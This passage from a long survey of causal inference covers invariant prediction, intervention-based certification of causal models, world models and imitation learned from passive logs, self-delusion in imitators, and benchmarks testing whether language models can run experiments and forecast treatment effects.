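which gives the true effect, $\gamma = -0.2$. This works because the extra noise is unrelated to $U$. If the second environment also changed how $U$ affects $X$ or $Y$, the answer would be wrong.

The number of possible sets doubles with each added variable, and there is probably no fast general method for finding the invariant ones. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments.

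### Experiments chosen to separate the surviving models

An experimenter who only wants to predict the effects of certain interventions can stop experimenting once all the remaining models predict the same effects. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure with a guarantee.

They first show what passive data cannot achieve. Let $R(P, P')$ be the share of permitted interventions on which models $P$ and $P'$ give different answers. For any method that returns a model $\hat P$ from passive data alone,

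$$\sup_{P^*} \mathbb{E}\,R(\hat P, P^*) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\max_{P, P'} R(P, P'),$$

where $P^*$ is the true model, and $P$, $P'$ and $P^*$ range over the models that fit the data perfectly. Whichever of two such models is true, the method returns the same answer, or the same random mixture of answers. Where the two models disagree about an intervention, $\hat P$ cannot match both, so its error rates against them add up to at least $R(P, P')$. One of the two rates must then be at least half of that. For example, if two models disagree on 40% of interventions, any method will be wrong on at least 20% of them, on average, when one of those models is true. More data do not help if the disagreement concerns combinations of values that never occur without intervention.

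The interventional separation selection procedure starts with all candidate models that fit the passive data and gives each intervention a penalty based on how far it departs from the observed situation.

1. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which two surviving candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted a different result.
4. Repeat until no intervention costing at most $R$ (here a fixed limit) separates any two survivors.

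If the true model was among the candidates, the procedure never discards it. The certificate is therefore that every model remaining when the procedure stops agrees with the true model on every permitted intervention within the cost limit. Anyone can check the stopping condition using only the remaining models. Several models may remain if they differ only on interventions outside the limit or in ways that the permitted measurements do not show.

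Choosing the cheapest intervention saves money but does not affect the guarantee. Finding it can be hard, because deciding whether two models disagree on some intervention below a given cost is NP-complete. Khanzadeh and colleagues use integer programming to check the entire set of candidates, since checking only a sample would not justify a certificate. When passive data are noisy, they also keep candidates that fit slightly worse than the best one, and the certificate then holds with a chosen probability.

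The procedure also requires repeated interventions on the same case with the noise held fixed. An auditor can run a neural network on many edited versions of one image, but a doctor cannot treat the same patient repeatedly from the same starting point.

### The coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, small digits are greenish and large ones reddish, so a network can get every label right from either shape or colour.

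Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, as often as labels based purely on colour do. The networks had learned the colour rule. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3% with enough data. (Random exploration in recorded behaviour can help in the same way.)

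For the main test, the researchers built 18 networks that process each digit separately and summarize it in a single internal unit. The auditor knew this structure but not how each unit depended on shape and colour. The candidate models had the right structure for 15 of the networks. Certifying one of these networks on one image, to within 0.05 in output probability, took 13.6 interventions on average, with a total cost of 4.0. Choosing at random among interventions that separate candidates raised the total cost to 5.3, and choosing at random among all interventions raised it to 33.9.

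The candidates included the true model for 96% of the images, and every certificate for those images was correct across 1,728 runs. For the other images, the auditor had excluded the true model based on the passive data, and 12% of the certificates were void, meaning that at least one surviving candidate was wrong about an intervention within the limit.

The remaining three networks had a hidden bypass, a separate component that read the pointer, so the internal unit that every candidate relied on had no effect. When the auditor only edited images, the certificates at the same cost limit were still correct. But when the auditor could also set the internal unit directly and the cost limit was 1, 97% of runs ended with a void certificate. The candidates all assigned the unit the same effect, so testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them.

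To catch such errors, Khanzadeh and colleagues added a validation phase, which checks the survivors' predictions against the network on randomly chosen interventions. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of the void certificates but missed the rest. Rarer errors take more checks to find. If the survivors are wrong on 5% of interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error.

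## World models trained on recorded actions

A world model is a learned model that an AI system uses to predict how its environment will change, often given an action. Developers train many of these models on logs of what a person or machine observed, what it did, and what happened next. These logs are passive data in the sense used so far, even though they record actions, because the person or machine chose each action in response to the circumstances.

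A model can learn $P(s' \mid h, a)$, the distribution of the next state $s'$ given the recorded history $h$ and the action $a$, from logs. A planner that compares actions needs $P(s' \mid h, do(a))$. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) give conditions under which the two are equal. Positivity must hold, and either the actions were randomized or no unmeasured factor affects both the action and the outcome given the recorded state. Otherwise, they write, the learned transition is "only a predictive conditional".

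Testing a world model on held-out logs checks only $P(s' \mid h, a)$. A model can therefore match this distribution exactly on any number of new logs and still give a planner wrong predictions about the effects of its actions.

### Actions that nobody tried

Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that the effects of actions can be unidentified from logs for two separate reasons. An action may never occur in the logs, or a hidden factor may influence the actions that do occur.

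Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the loading bay by a corridor or a ramp, and has always taken the corridor. Its logs are equally consistent with the ramp being a good shortcut and with the robot tipping over on it. A neural network trained on the logs will still return a prediction for the ramp, but the data don't constrain that prediction.

Yu calculates how much a learner can lose from this ignorance. Let the corridor be worth 1/2, and the ramp either 1 or 0. A learner that has only the logs must choose the ramp with the same probability $p$ in both warehouses. It loses $(1-p)/2$ on average if the ramp is good and $p/2$ if it is bad, so its worst-case loss is at least 1/4. A robot that copies the recorded behaviour never tries the ramp, so it loses 1/2 if the ramp is good. A single trip up the ramp would reveal which warehouse the robot is in and remove the loss.

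Planning tends to make such errors worse. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that a planner searches for actions with high predicted value, which leads it to actions whose value the model overestimates.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, show that untried actions can also make it impossible to explain a failure. An agent that plans with a world model may do badly because the model is wrong or because the planner is poor. In their construction, success is worth 1 and there are three actions:

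- Action 0 always fails.
- Action 1 succeeds with an unknown probability $q$.
- Action 2 always succeeds, but the planner never considers it.

The world model predicts that all three actions will fail. The planner compares actions 0 and 1, finds a tie and takes action 0, which fails exactly as the model predicted. With a correct model, the planner would have succeeded with probability $q$. The model's error therefore accounts for $q$ of the loss, and the planner's narrow search accounts for the other $1 - q$. But the agent never takes action 1, so its logs are the same for every $q$. Zhu and colleagues prove that any estimate of the planner's share is wrong by at least 1/2 on average for some value of $q$, however many episodes the logs contain. By this measure, always guessing 1/2 does as well as any other method.

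One simulation used 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in the effect of one untried action. Attributions of failure based on passive logs were right 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. Targeted evidence about the untried action raised accuracy to 100%.

### A doctor who sees more than the record shows

Hidden information can bias a model even when every action is common in the data. In an invented example, a hospital's records describe a group of patients identically. Half of them are pale and sweating, which the doctor notices but does not write down. She gives a drug to 90% of the pale, sweating patients and 10% of the others.

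| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pale and sweating | 50% | 30% |
| Others | 90% | 80% |

The drug helps both groups. But 90% of the patients who received it were pale and sweating, so the recovery rate among treated patients is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 54\%$. Among untreated patients it is $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 75\%$. With enough data, a world model learns these two rates, and they hold in new records of the same doctor's work.

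| Policy | Predicted recovery rate | Actual recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 54% | 70% |
| Treat nobody | 75% | 55% |
| Let the doctor decide | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Treat a random half | 64.5% | 62.5% |

A planner using this model would treat nobody. The model predicts that this would raise the recovery rate from 64.5% to 75%, but the rate would actually fall to 55%.

The last row shows the result when a system learns to imitate the doctor. The system learns that she treats half of these patients, but it can't see the signs she uses to choose which half, so two fewer patients in every hundred recover than under her care. However, the system's own logs would be more useful than the doctor's. Its choices don't depend on the hidden signs, so its logs would show the true rates of 70% and 55%.

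Yu's proof uses an extreme version of this situation. A demonstrator sees a fair coin and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment the outcome copies the action, and in the other it copies the coin. Both environments produce identical logs, and each action appears in half of them. But forcing action 1 produces outcome 1 every time in the first environment and only half the time in the second.

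### Controllers that predict a future and then act

Some recent robot controllers, called world-action models, predict the future and then infer an action consistent with it. Yu asks whether this gives them an advantage over systems that copy recorded actions directly. With unlimited data and perfect training, it does not, because both kinds of system take each action as often as the demonstrator did in the same recorded situation.

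In the hospital, such a controller would predict recovery for 64.5% of patients. The doctor gave the drug to 42% of the recorded patients who recovered and to 65% of those who did not. A controller that follows these rates would give the drug to a fraction $0.645 \times 0.42 + 0.355 \times 0.65 \approx 0.5$ of patients, which is again the doctor's overall rate. Yu acknowledges that predicting the future may still help a system learn from limited data.

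A developer might try to improve the controller by always asking for the action associated with recovery. In the hospital, only 42% of patients would then get the drug, and the recovery rate would fall to about 61%, because patients who went without the drug in these records tended to be less ill.

The controller's two parts can also be combined into an ordinary action-conditioned model:

$$P(y \mid h, a) = \frac{P(y \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, y)}{P(a \mid h)}.$$

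A planner could then compare actions explicitly, but for the hospital this formula just returns 54% and 75%. A planner given the true effects would treat everyone and achieve 70%, which is better than the doctor's result.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) was an early warning about learning from recorded actions. It found that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. One of the paper's reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) describes a self-driving car trained on images that include the turn signal on the dashboard. The signal predicts the human driver's steering very well, but it is on because the driver has already decided to turn, so it can't guide a system that has to make that decision itself.

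The doctor's records contain too little information, whereas the driver's images include a variable that the imitator would do better to ignore. The imitator cannot tell from the logs which variables to ignore, because a rule based on the signal and one based on the road fit the logs about equally well.

According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies for many possible causal graphs at once, then use targeted interventions to find the right graph. These interventions are either letting the system act in the environment or asking the expert what to do. In their experiments, they found causal confusion in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings, and compared the remedy with other imitation methods.

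*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) later proposed a method that needs no expert queries. The method varies the system's starting state and uses the results to decide which observations to hide from the imitator. In two simulated control tasks, it performed almost as well as an imitator from which the researchers had removed the confusing observations by hand. *Causal Machine Learning* reports the same kind of confusion in three tasks where systems learned what people want from their preferences between pairs of robot trajectories. The confusion occurred even with large numbers of comparisons.

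Bareinboim and colleagues give a complete graphical condition for when cloning an expert's behaviour can match the expert's performance when some information is hidden. The hospital example does not meet this condition, as the two-point loss shows.

### Random actions in the demonstrations

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studies how much it helps to add random actions to the logs. The data came from simulated teams of agents in three tasks: opening two doors in the right order, reaching their goals without colliding, and passing each other in a corridor with room for only one. Each agent followed an expert policy with probability $1 - \sigma$ and otherwise acted at random, with $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.99. Most of the world models used a causal graph, learned from the same data, to limit which variables each prediction could depend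 on, but one type used no graph.

Ghosh tested the models on an adversarial policy that was very different from the demonstrations. Errors fell steadily as $\sigma$ rose, by up to a factor of 100 in the navigation task. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs also tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But this correlation disappeared among models trained with the same $\sigma$, and among these models the graph-free model did as well as the main graph-based one. Graph quality and predictive accuracy were correlated because $\sigma$ affected both.

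A graph did help in some cases. When the agents saw only part of their surroundings and Ghosh stretched the two-door room, the best graph-based model had about half the error of the graph-free one. But a model given a deliberately corrupted graph did worse than one with no graph.

These experiments are mainly evidence about untried actions. Ghosh assumes that the agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through their actions, so if the log contains the full state and everyone's actions, there is no hidden confounder like the one in the hospital example. Purely expert demonstrations lack variety, which random actions supply.

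They supply it only for the surroundings in which the data were collected. When Ghosh rearranged the rooms, the typical error was 1.9 times the error in the original layout at the lowest $\sigma$ and 5.3 times at the highest. Part of the increase in this ratio may reflect smaller errors in the original layout at high $\sigma$, but the models clearly did not learn about unfamiliar spaces from the added randomness.

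### Language-model agents with several tools

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) considers language-model agents that coordinate separate modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. If a hidden factor affects both an action in one module and a later state in another, even the best predictor learned from passive data has an error that more data cannot remove. The error can grow, shrink or cancel as it passes through further modules.

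In a simulated system, increasing the strength of the hidden factor from 0 to 1 raised an observational model's mean squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. In a separate test, the causal model's advantage fell by about half when the recorded action contained more information about the hidden factor.

Song and Cai also built CausalCompose, which learns how modules affect one another and checks proposed actions against what it has learned. They compared it with other approaches on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and customer-service tasks (τ-bench). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

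| World model | Household | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Based on observed sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Given the true causal structure | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Knowing the true causal structure helped the agent complete only one more of the 134 household tasks than it did with no world model. On τ-bench, drawing the agent's attention to its current goal raised its success rate from 45% to 75% without changing the causal structure. Much of CausalCompose's advantage therefore probably comes from how it uses causal information. Song and Cai describe the agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

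CausalCompose also treats every executed action as an intervention. This is reasonable when the agent chose the action using only recorded information, but not when the logs come from human staff who knew more. The system accepts a link between two modules after a single matching response, so Song and Cai's theorem guarantees that it will eventually find the true links, but not that it will leave out false ones.

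### Actions inferred from video

Video of people doing things is far more plentiful than logs of robot actions, so many developers now train world models on it. A model that predicts the next frames without being given an action can only average over what people usually do. In the hospital example, it would predict a 64.5% chance of recovery whatever action the planner was considering.

When video has no recorded actions, developers use a second model to infer them, often by comparing the frames before and after. This can introduce errors that recorded actions would not have. Suppose people in a set of videos push a block, and one push in five fails because the block is stuck. If the second model labels a clip as a push only when the block moves, the world model will learn that pushing always works, when it actually works 80% of the time. More video labelled in the same way will not correct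 this error, because the label depends on the outcome.

Video also leaves out much of what guided the person, such as how heavy an object felt. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effects of actions are generally not identifiable in this setting, even if researchers can reset the environment and try again. If a robot then fails at a task, the cause may be the world model, the inferred actions or the translation from a human hand to a robot gripper. Likewise, a successful test supports only the combination of all three.

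### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for hidden information is to record it. If the hospital noted which patients were pale and sweating, back-door adjustment would recover the true rates of 70% and 55%. Yu and colleagues say that fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots already record this information, because their logs contain everything the controller used. It is harder to record what human experts use, since they may not know what they are responding to.

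Recording more variables is not always enough. If the doctor had treated all the pale patients and none of the others, positivity would have failed, as it did in the clinic where the physician decided by age alone. Extra variables can also mislead an imitator, as the turn signal example shows.

Randomizing some actions deals with both problems. Suppose a random-number generator decides the treatment for 1,000 of the hospital's next 10,000 patients. These patients alone would give an unbiased estimate of the drug's 15-point benefit, with a standard error of about three points. However, about 20 fewer of them would recover than if the doctor had decided.

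The log must also mark which decisions were random. If a developer trained a model on all 10,000 records without that information, the predicted recovery rate would move only from 54% to 56% with the drug and from 75% to 73% without it. More than 58% of decisions would have to be random for the model to predict a higher recovery rate with the drug than without it.

Random actions can be dangerous or self-defeating in other settings. In Ghosh's narrow corridor, they disrupted the cooperation the models were supposed to learn from. Ghosh advises against uniform randomization outside simulation without a separate safety layer, and suggests randomizing only where it is most informative.

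Another approach is to check a world model's recommendations before following them. Zhu and colleagues accept a proposed action only if its predicted advantage exceeds an upper limit on the model's error. They tested this rule with a small language model on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software tools. The agent succeeded on 69% of tasks by itself, on 23% when it always followed the world model's recommendations, and on 78% with the rule. Setting the error limit requires evidence from real outcomes, and the amount needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so verifying an advantage half as large takes four times as many trials. However, the same trials can be used to check many decisions. In one simulation, 664 trials were enough to check 200 later decisions, compared with 350,400 trials when each decision was checked separately. This assumes researchers can try any action from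 any state, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing world models by intervention. The tester returns the system to the same starting point several times, executes a different action each time, and compares the results with the model's predictions. They also propose measuring the exploitability gap, which is the predicted value of a policy optimized inside the model minus its real value. For the hospital's planner, the gap is $75 - 55 = 20$ percentage points. They surveyed roughly forty papers on world models for decision-making and found that only about a dozen checked whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap.

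Such tests take a lot of work on real robots because exact resets are difficult and each policy needs many trials. Yu and colleagues suggest, at a minimum, comparing a few actions from matched starting points, ranking three to five policies of clearly different quality, and executing the plans that the model scores highest. They acknowledge that this provides weaker evidence than their full protocol.

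Executing the highest-scoring plans is probably the most useful of these checks for someone about to deploy a planner, because it tests the model on the plans the planner would choose. In the hospital, it would mean withholding the drug from 100 randomly chosen patients. About 55 would recover instead of the predicted 75, which is enough to expose the error, but the test would prevent the recovery of about ten patients who would have recovered under the doctor's care.

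## Language models and knowledge of interventions gained from text

A world model that learns only from the doctor's records in the hospital example wrongly predicts that patients do better without the drug. If the training data also include a journal article that reports the correct recovery rates from a randomized trial with similar patients, a language model can learn these rates without treating anyone, because it learns by predicting the next word of existing text.

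Whether training on text is "purely observational" depends on what the phrase means. Training is passive if the model does not influence the data it receives, but those data may still describe experiments and other deliberate actions, along with their results. Whether the trained model can act, for instance by running its own experiment, is a separate question. Passive training excludes causal knowledge only if the data contain no information about interventions and nobody supplies causal assumptions.

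### Causal facts as data

Language models can learn about interventions from text without contradicting the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the theorem compares observations and interventions on the same variables, and text adds other variables. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call one SCM "meta" with respect to a second if we can use the first SCM's observational distribution to answer interventional questions about the second.

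In their example, half of all countries are rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if one coin lands heads and wins many Nobel prizes if another does, while poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. If every country were made to eat more chocolate, a quarter would still win many prizes. National statistics on chocolate and prizes can't show this, but an encyclopedia entry stating that wealth drives both can, and reading the entry requires no intervention.

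Researchers describe training data in conflicting ways. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) assumes that models learn only from observational, factual data. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific text is full of statements about what happens when someone clamps or changes a variable. The second description fits real training corpora better, although such statements don't help with a system that nobody has written about.

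Text also contains false causal claims, and a model will learn some of them. Even a correct causal graph may not be enough, because a model with the wrong observational distribution has no guarantee of correct interventional answers (*Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, 2025). In the training-programme example, a model that has the correct graph but overestimates the share of motivated people will predict too high an employment rate for the case where everyone enrols.

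### Learning to experiment by imitation

A model trained on accounts of experiments can learn how to experiment, as well as what the experiments found. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) recorded an expert program as it experimented on systems of five variables, $A$ to $E$, each with a new causal graph. The program intervened on every variable in turn and observed what changed. It was then given a variable to maximize and chose the best intervention for the graph it had found. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the program's actions, without letting the network act during training.

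In every training graph, $D$ had no direct or indirect effect on $E$. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on $E$ ran through $D$. During testing, the network carried out its own interventions and then chose interventions to maximize $E$. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices agreed with the optimal policy more often than with any of four simpler rules, such as choosing by correlation or repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value.

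In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to intervene once on each of those five and on nothing else, even for combinations that were not in its training data.

This works because the network learns a strategy during training and learns the facts about the new causal graph from interventions at test time. Testing every variable is a fixed routine that is easy to copy, and the best action afterward depends only on what the network has seen. In a follow-up experiment, observing the new system without intervening was not enough.

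The recordings had to contain interventions and their outcomes, and the graphs were small and had no feedback. In a harder task with images, the networks learned less readily unless they also learned to predict written explanations of the results. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out by experiment which of colour, shape or texture earned a reward. After four worked examples, Chinchilla could solve cases where the rewarded feature had never been the correct answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

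*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 in which imitators learned the causal structures in their training data but failed on new ones.

Models can also fail to use experimental evidence they receive. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language-model-style networks on simulated systems. The networks were then tested on 50 systems in which a hidden confounder made $X$ and $Y$ negatively correlated, although raising $X$ raised $Y$. Each question came with four records. A network that always received experimental records got the direction of the effect right in 41 systems and reversed it in 4. When half the records were passive, the direction was right in 18 systems and reversed in 19.

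Doubling the number of experimental records did not fix this problem, but deleting the passive records largely did. With only passive records, the network reversed the effect in 29 systems. This is a less serious failure, because four passive records could not have determined the direction.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues accept that text contains causal facts but doubt that language models do more than repeat them. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact appeared in its training data and repeating it minimized the training error. On this view, a model that correctly answers whether higher altitude lowers temperature is like a person who read the answer in an encyclopedia rather than working it out from measurements.

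Proving the conjecture would require tracing how the causal facts got into the training data and showing that reciting them was the best way to reduce the training error. The paper concedes that both are nearly infeasible. Its experiments measured how often models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation answered correctly, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

Questions about familiar subjects can't settle the dispute, because recall and inference lead to the same answer. The Corr2Cause benchmark, described in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026), reduces the role of recall by asking what follows from stated correlations. A stronger test uses a random causal graph whose variables have invented names, or familiar names assigned at random so that recalled facts mislead. If a model can still find out which variables affect which, the conjecture is wrong. A failure supports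 the conjecture only if the model had enough evidence to determine the answer.

The link from $D$ to $E$ was a small test of this kind, since it appeared in no training recording. Someone who holds the parrot view could fairly reply that the network had only reproduced a strategy instead of a fact, but a strategy that works on new systems provides most of what people want from causal reasoning.

### Self-delusion

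A passively trained model can predict an expert perfectly and still go wrong when it acts in the expert's place. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside correctly learns that

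$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = 1.$$

The expert opened each box equally often, so a model that imitates her picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because in its training data an opened box always contained one. The probability it needs is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's own choice is not evidence of where the prize is. The hidden location confounds the expert's choice and the outcome, just as the patients' unrecorded symptoms did in the hospital.

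Feedback from the world may not correct the error. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Let $\theta$ be the best machine, $a$ the machine played and $o$ the result. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

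Suppose the imitator starts with no idea which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

| Probability that machine 3 is best | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing it | 60% | 20% |
| After losing | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing, when it should become less confident. In one simulated run of this kind, the imitator played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds. When the model treated its own choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

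In a conversation, a language model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own earlier output. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. A model may write the same sentence as a guess and then continue as if the writer had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has told it that the menu is tacos. They add that training a new model on such output would reinforce the delusion.

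Their remedy is to treat the model's past actions as interventions, which removes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$. For a neural network, this requires a kind of training they call counterfactual teaching. The network chooses an action, and the environment responds. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what she would have done at that point. The network learns to predict her answer, and it learns to predict observations in the ordinary way.

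This requires an expert who is available during training. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because they do not show what would have followed a different action. Another recording may begin with that action, but the hidden facts may be different in that case. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem, though a minor one when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

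The recordings of Lampinen and colleagues avoid the problem in the five-variable task because the expert relied on experimental results that were also available to the network. For other cases, *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests that a model could first learn the structure of a task from recordings and then lose its delusions through a smaller amount of training on its own actions. Developers already train many language models further on their own output, so self-delusion is probably a weaker objection to current systems than to purely predictive ones.

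### Tests on unfamiliar systems

Several tests from 2026 let language models run experiments on systems they can't have read about. The hardest, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), simulates a greenhouse, data centre or other production system whose output has dropped, and gives the model 15 experiments to find a remedy. Each system has about 25 controls with realistic names, but *ACED* assigns their causal roles at random. To pass, a model must explain the cause and recommend a remedy that recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement.

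OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Recall of causal facts can't explain these successes. Astra found a working remedy in 56% of the systems where the passive correlation pointed in the wrong direction, but in only 6% of those with two independent causes, where no model did better.

The same models do much better when someone else chooses the question. In a companion test with simpler yes-or-no, marginal and conditional questions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one agent design. In its first run of the repair task, Astra tested a control that mattered, in the helpful direction, in 89% of systems, but tried a working remedy in only half. Its failed answers most often left out a second control or used the wrong dose.

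Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results, since the models were given only their own notes and the latest result. Giving Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56%. A simple program that ranked the controls by correlation and then tested them found working remedies in 51% of systems, compared with 53% for Astra. However, the program was poor at explaining the cause.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *CausaLab* with the parrot objection in mind. A model studies invented crystals governed by a random SCM and predicts the frequency of a new crystal. Given only passive records from a six-variable SCM, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graphs scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and false arrows.

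When the model could also choose interventions, its graph score rose to 0.80, while its accuracy fell to 80%. Some errors in the passive condition may have been unavoidable, since passive records often don't determine which way an arrow points. The accuracy figure is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because the model could see the new crystal's other properties and did not have to predict the effect of changing them.

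On small problems, strong models match or exceed people. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a machine that certain objects switch on, either singly or only together. GPT-5 identified the objects and the rule in all 24 trials where one object was enough and in 22 of 24 where the machine needed two. Among adults who chose their own tests, 48 of 51 did so when one object was enough and 34 of 51 when the machine needed two. Weaker models did much worse on the two-object rule, and one solved it only once.

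Classical algorithms remain competitive with language models. In Deb, Shah and Krishnan's *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), a version of the PC algorithm that chose its own interventions scored 43% on recovering arrows, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 32%, random graphs at 24% and GPT-5.4 at 23%. The researchers present these results as a calibration of the benchmark, so small differences mean little.

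*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argued that language models handle precise numbers too poorly to infer causes from data. This weakness matters less for agents that can analyse the data with code, as the agents in the repair task could.

### Forecasting real experiments

Familiar subjects can also provide a fair test if the results are new. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomized, and asked the models to forecast the effects. The models could not search the web, and the studies' results came out after the models' training data ended.

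GPT-6 Astra predicted 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect from the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082, and Astra's mean squared error was also 39% lower. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) had earlier reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, but these came from the published literature, so the model tested may have read about some of the results.

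Vivalt's forecasts are good evidence that text contains usable information about interventions, and that models can apply it to experiments they have not read about. The forecasts presumably rely on what earlier studies found about similar programmes. Such knowledge is useless in the repair task because the causal roles are random.

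## What an agent's competence implies about its causal model

An agent's training data limit what it can know about interventions, but its behaviour is also evidence of what it knows. If an agent keeps choosing well while its environment changes, its choices must contain some information about causes. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the state of the system it controls, and a regulator that always does the same thing would meet that condition. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although people often cite it as proof of that.

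### Low regret under many shifts

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result. They model the environment as a set of variables with a causal graph and no latent confounders, although the agent may observe only some of the variables. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then alters the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but gives it no chance to practise. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest achievable.

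The theorem covers local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. It also covers mixtures, which apply different local interventions at random with chosen probabilities. An experimenter can define all of these without knowing the causal graph.

The result also assumes that the decision does not affect the utility through the environment, which holds for most prediction and classification tasks. Finally, it assumes that no single policy is optimal for every distribution of the environment, since an agent with such a policy would never need to adapt.

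For almost all environments of this kind, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, the policies determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and it may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

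The exceptions have measure zero. In one exception, $X$ affects only the spread of $Y$, and the utility is the decision plus $Y$. Changing $X$ then never changes the best decision, so we can learn nothing about $X$ from the agent's choices.

### Reading the model from the choices

The genes $Y$ and $Z$ from the earlier example show how the proof works. $Z$ is active in 90% of cells where $Y$ is active, in 30% of the others and in 60% overall, which fits both $Y \to Z$ and $Z \to Y$. These probabilities match those in an example by Ceriscioli and Mohan in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

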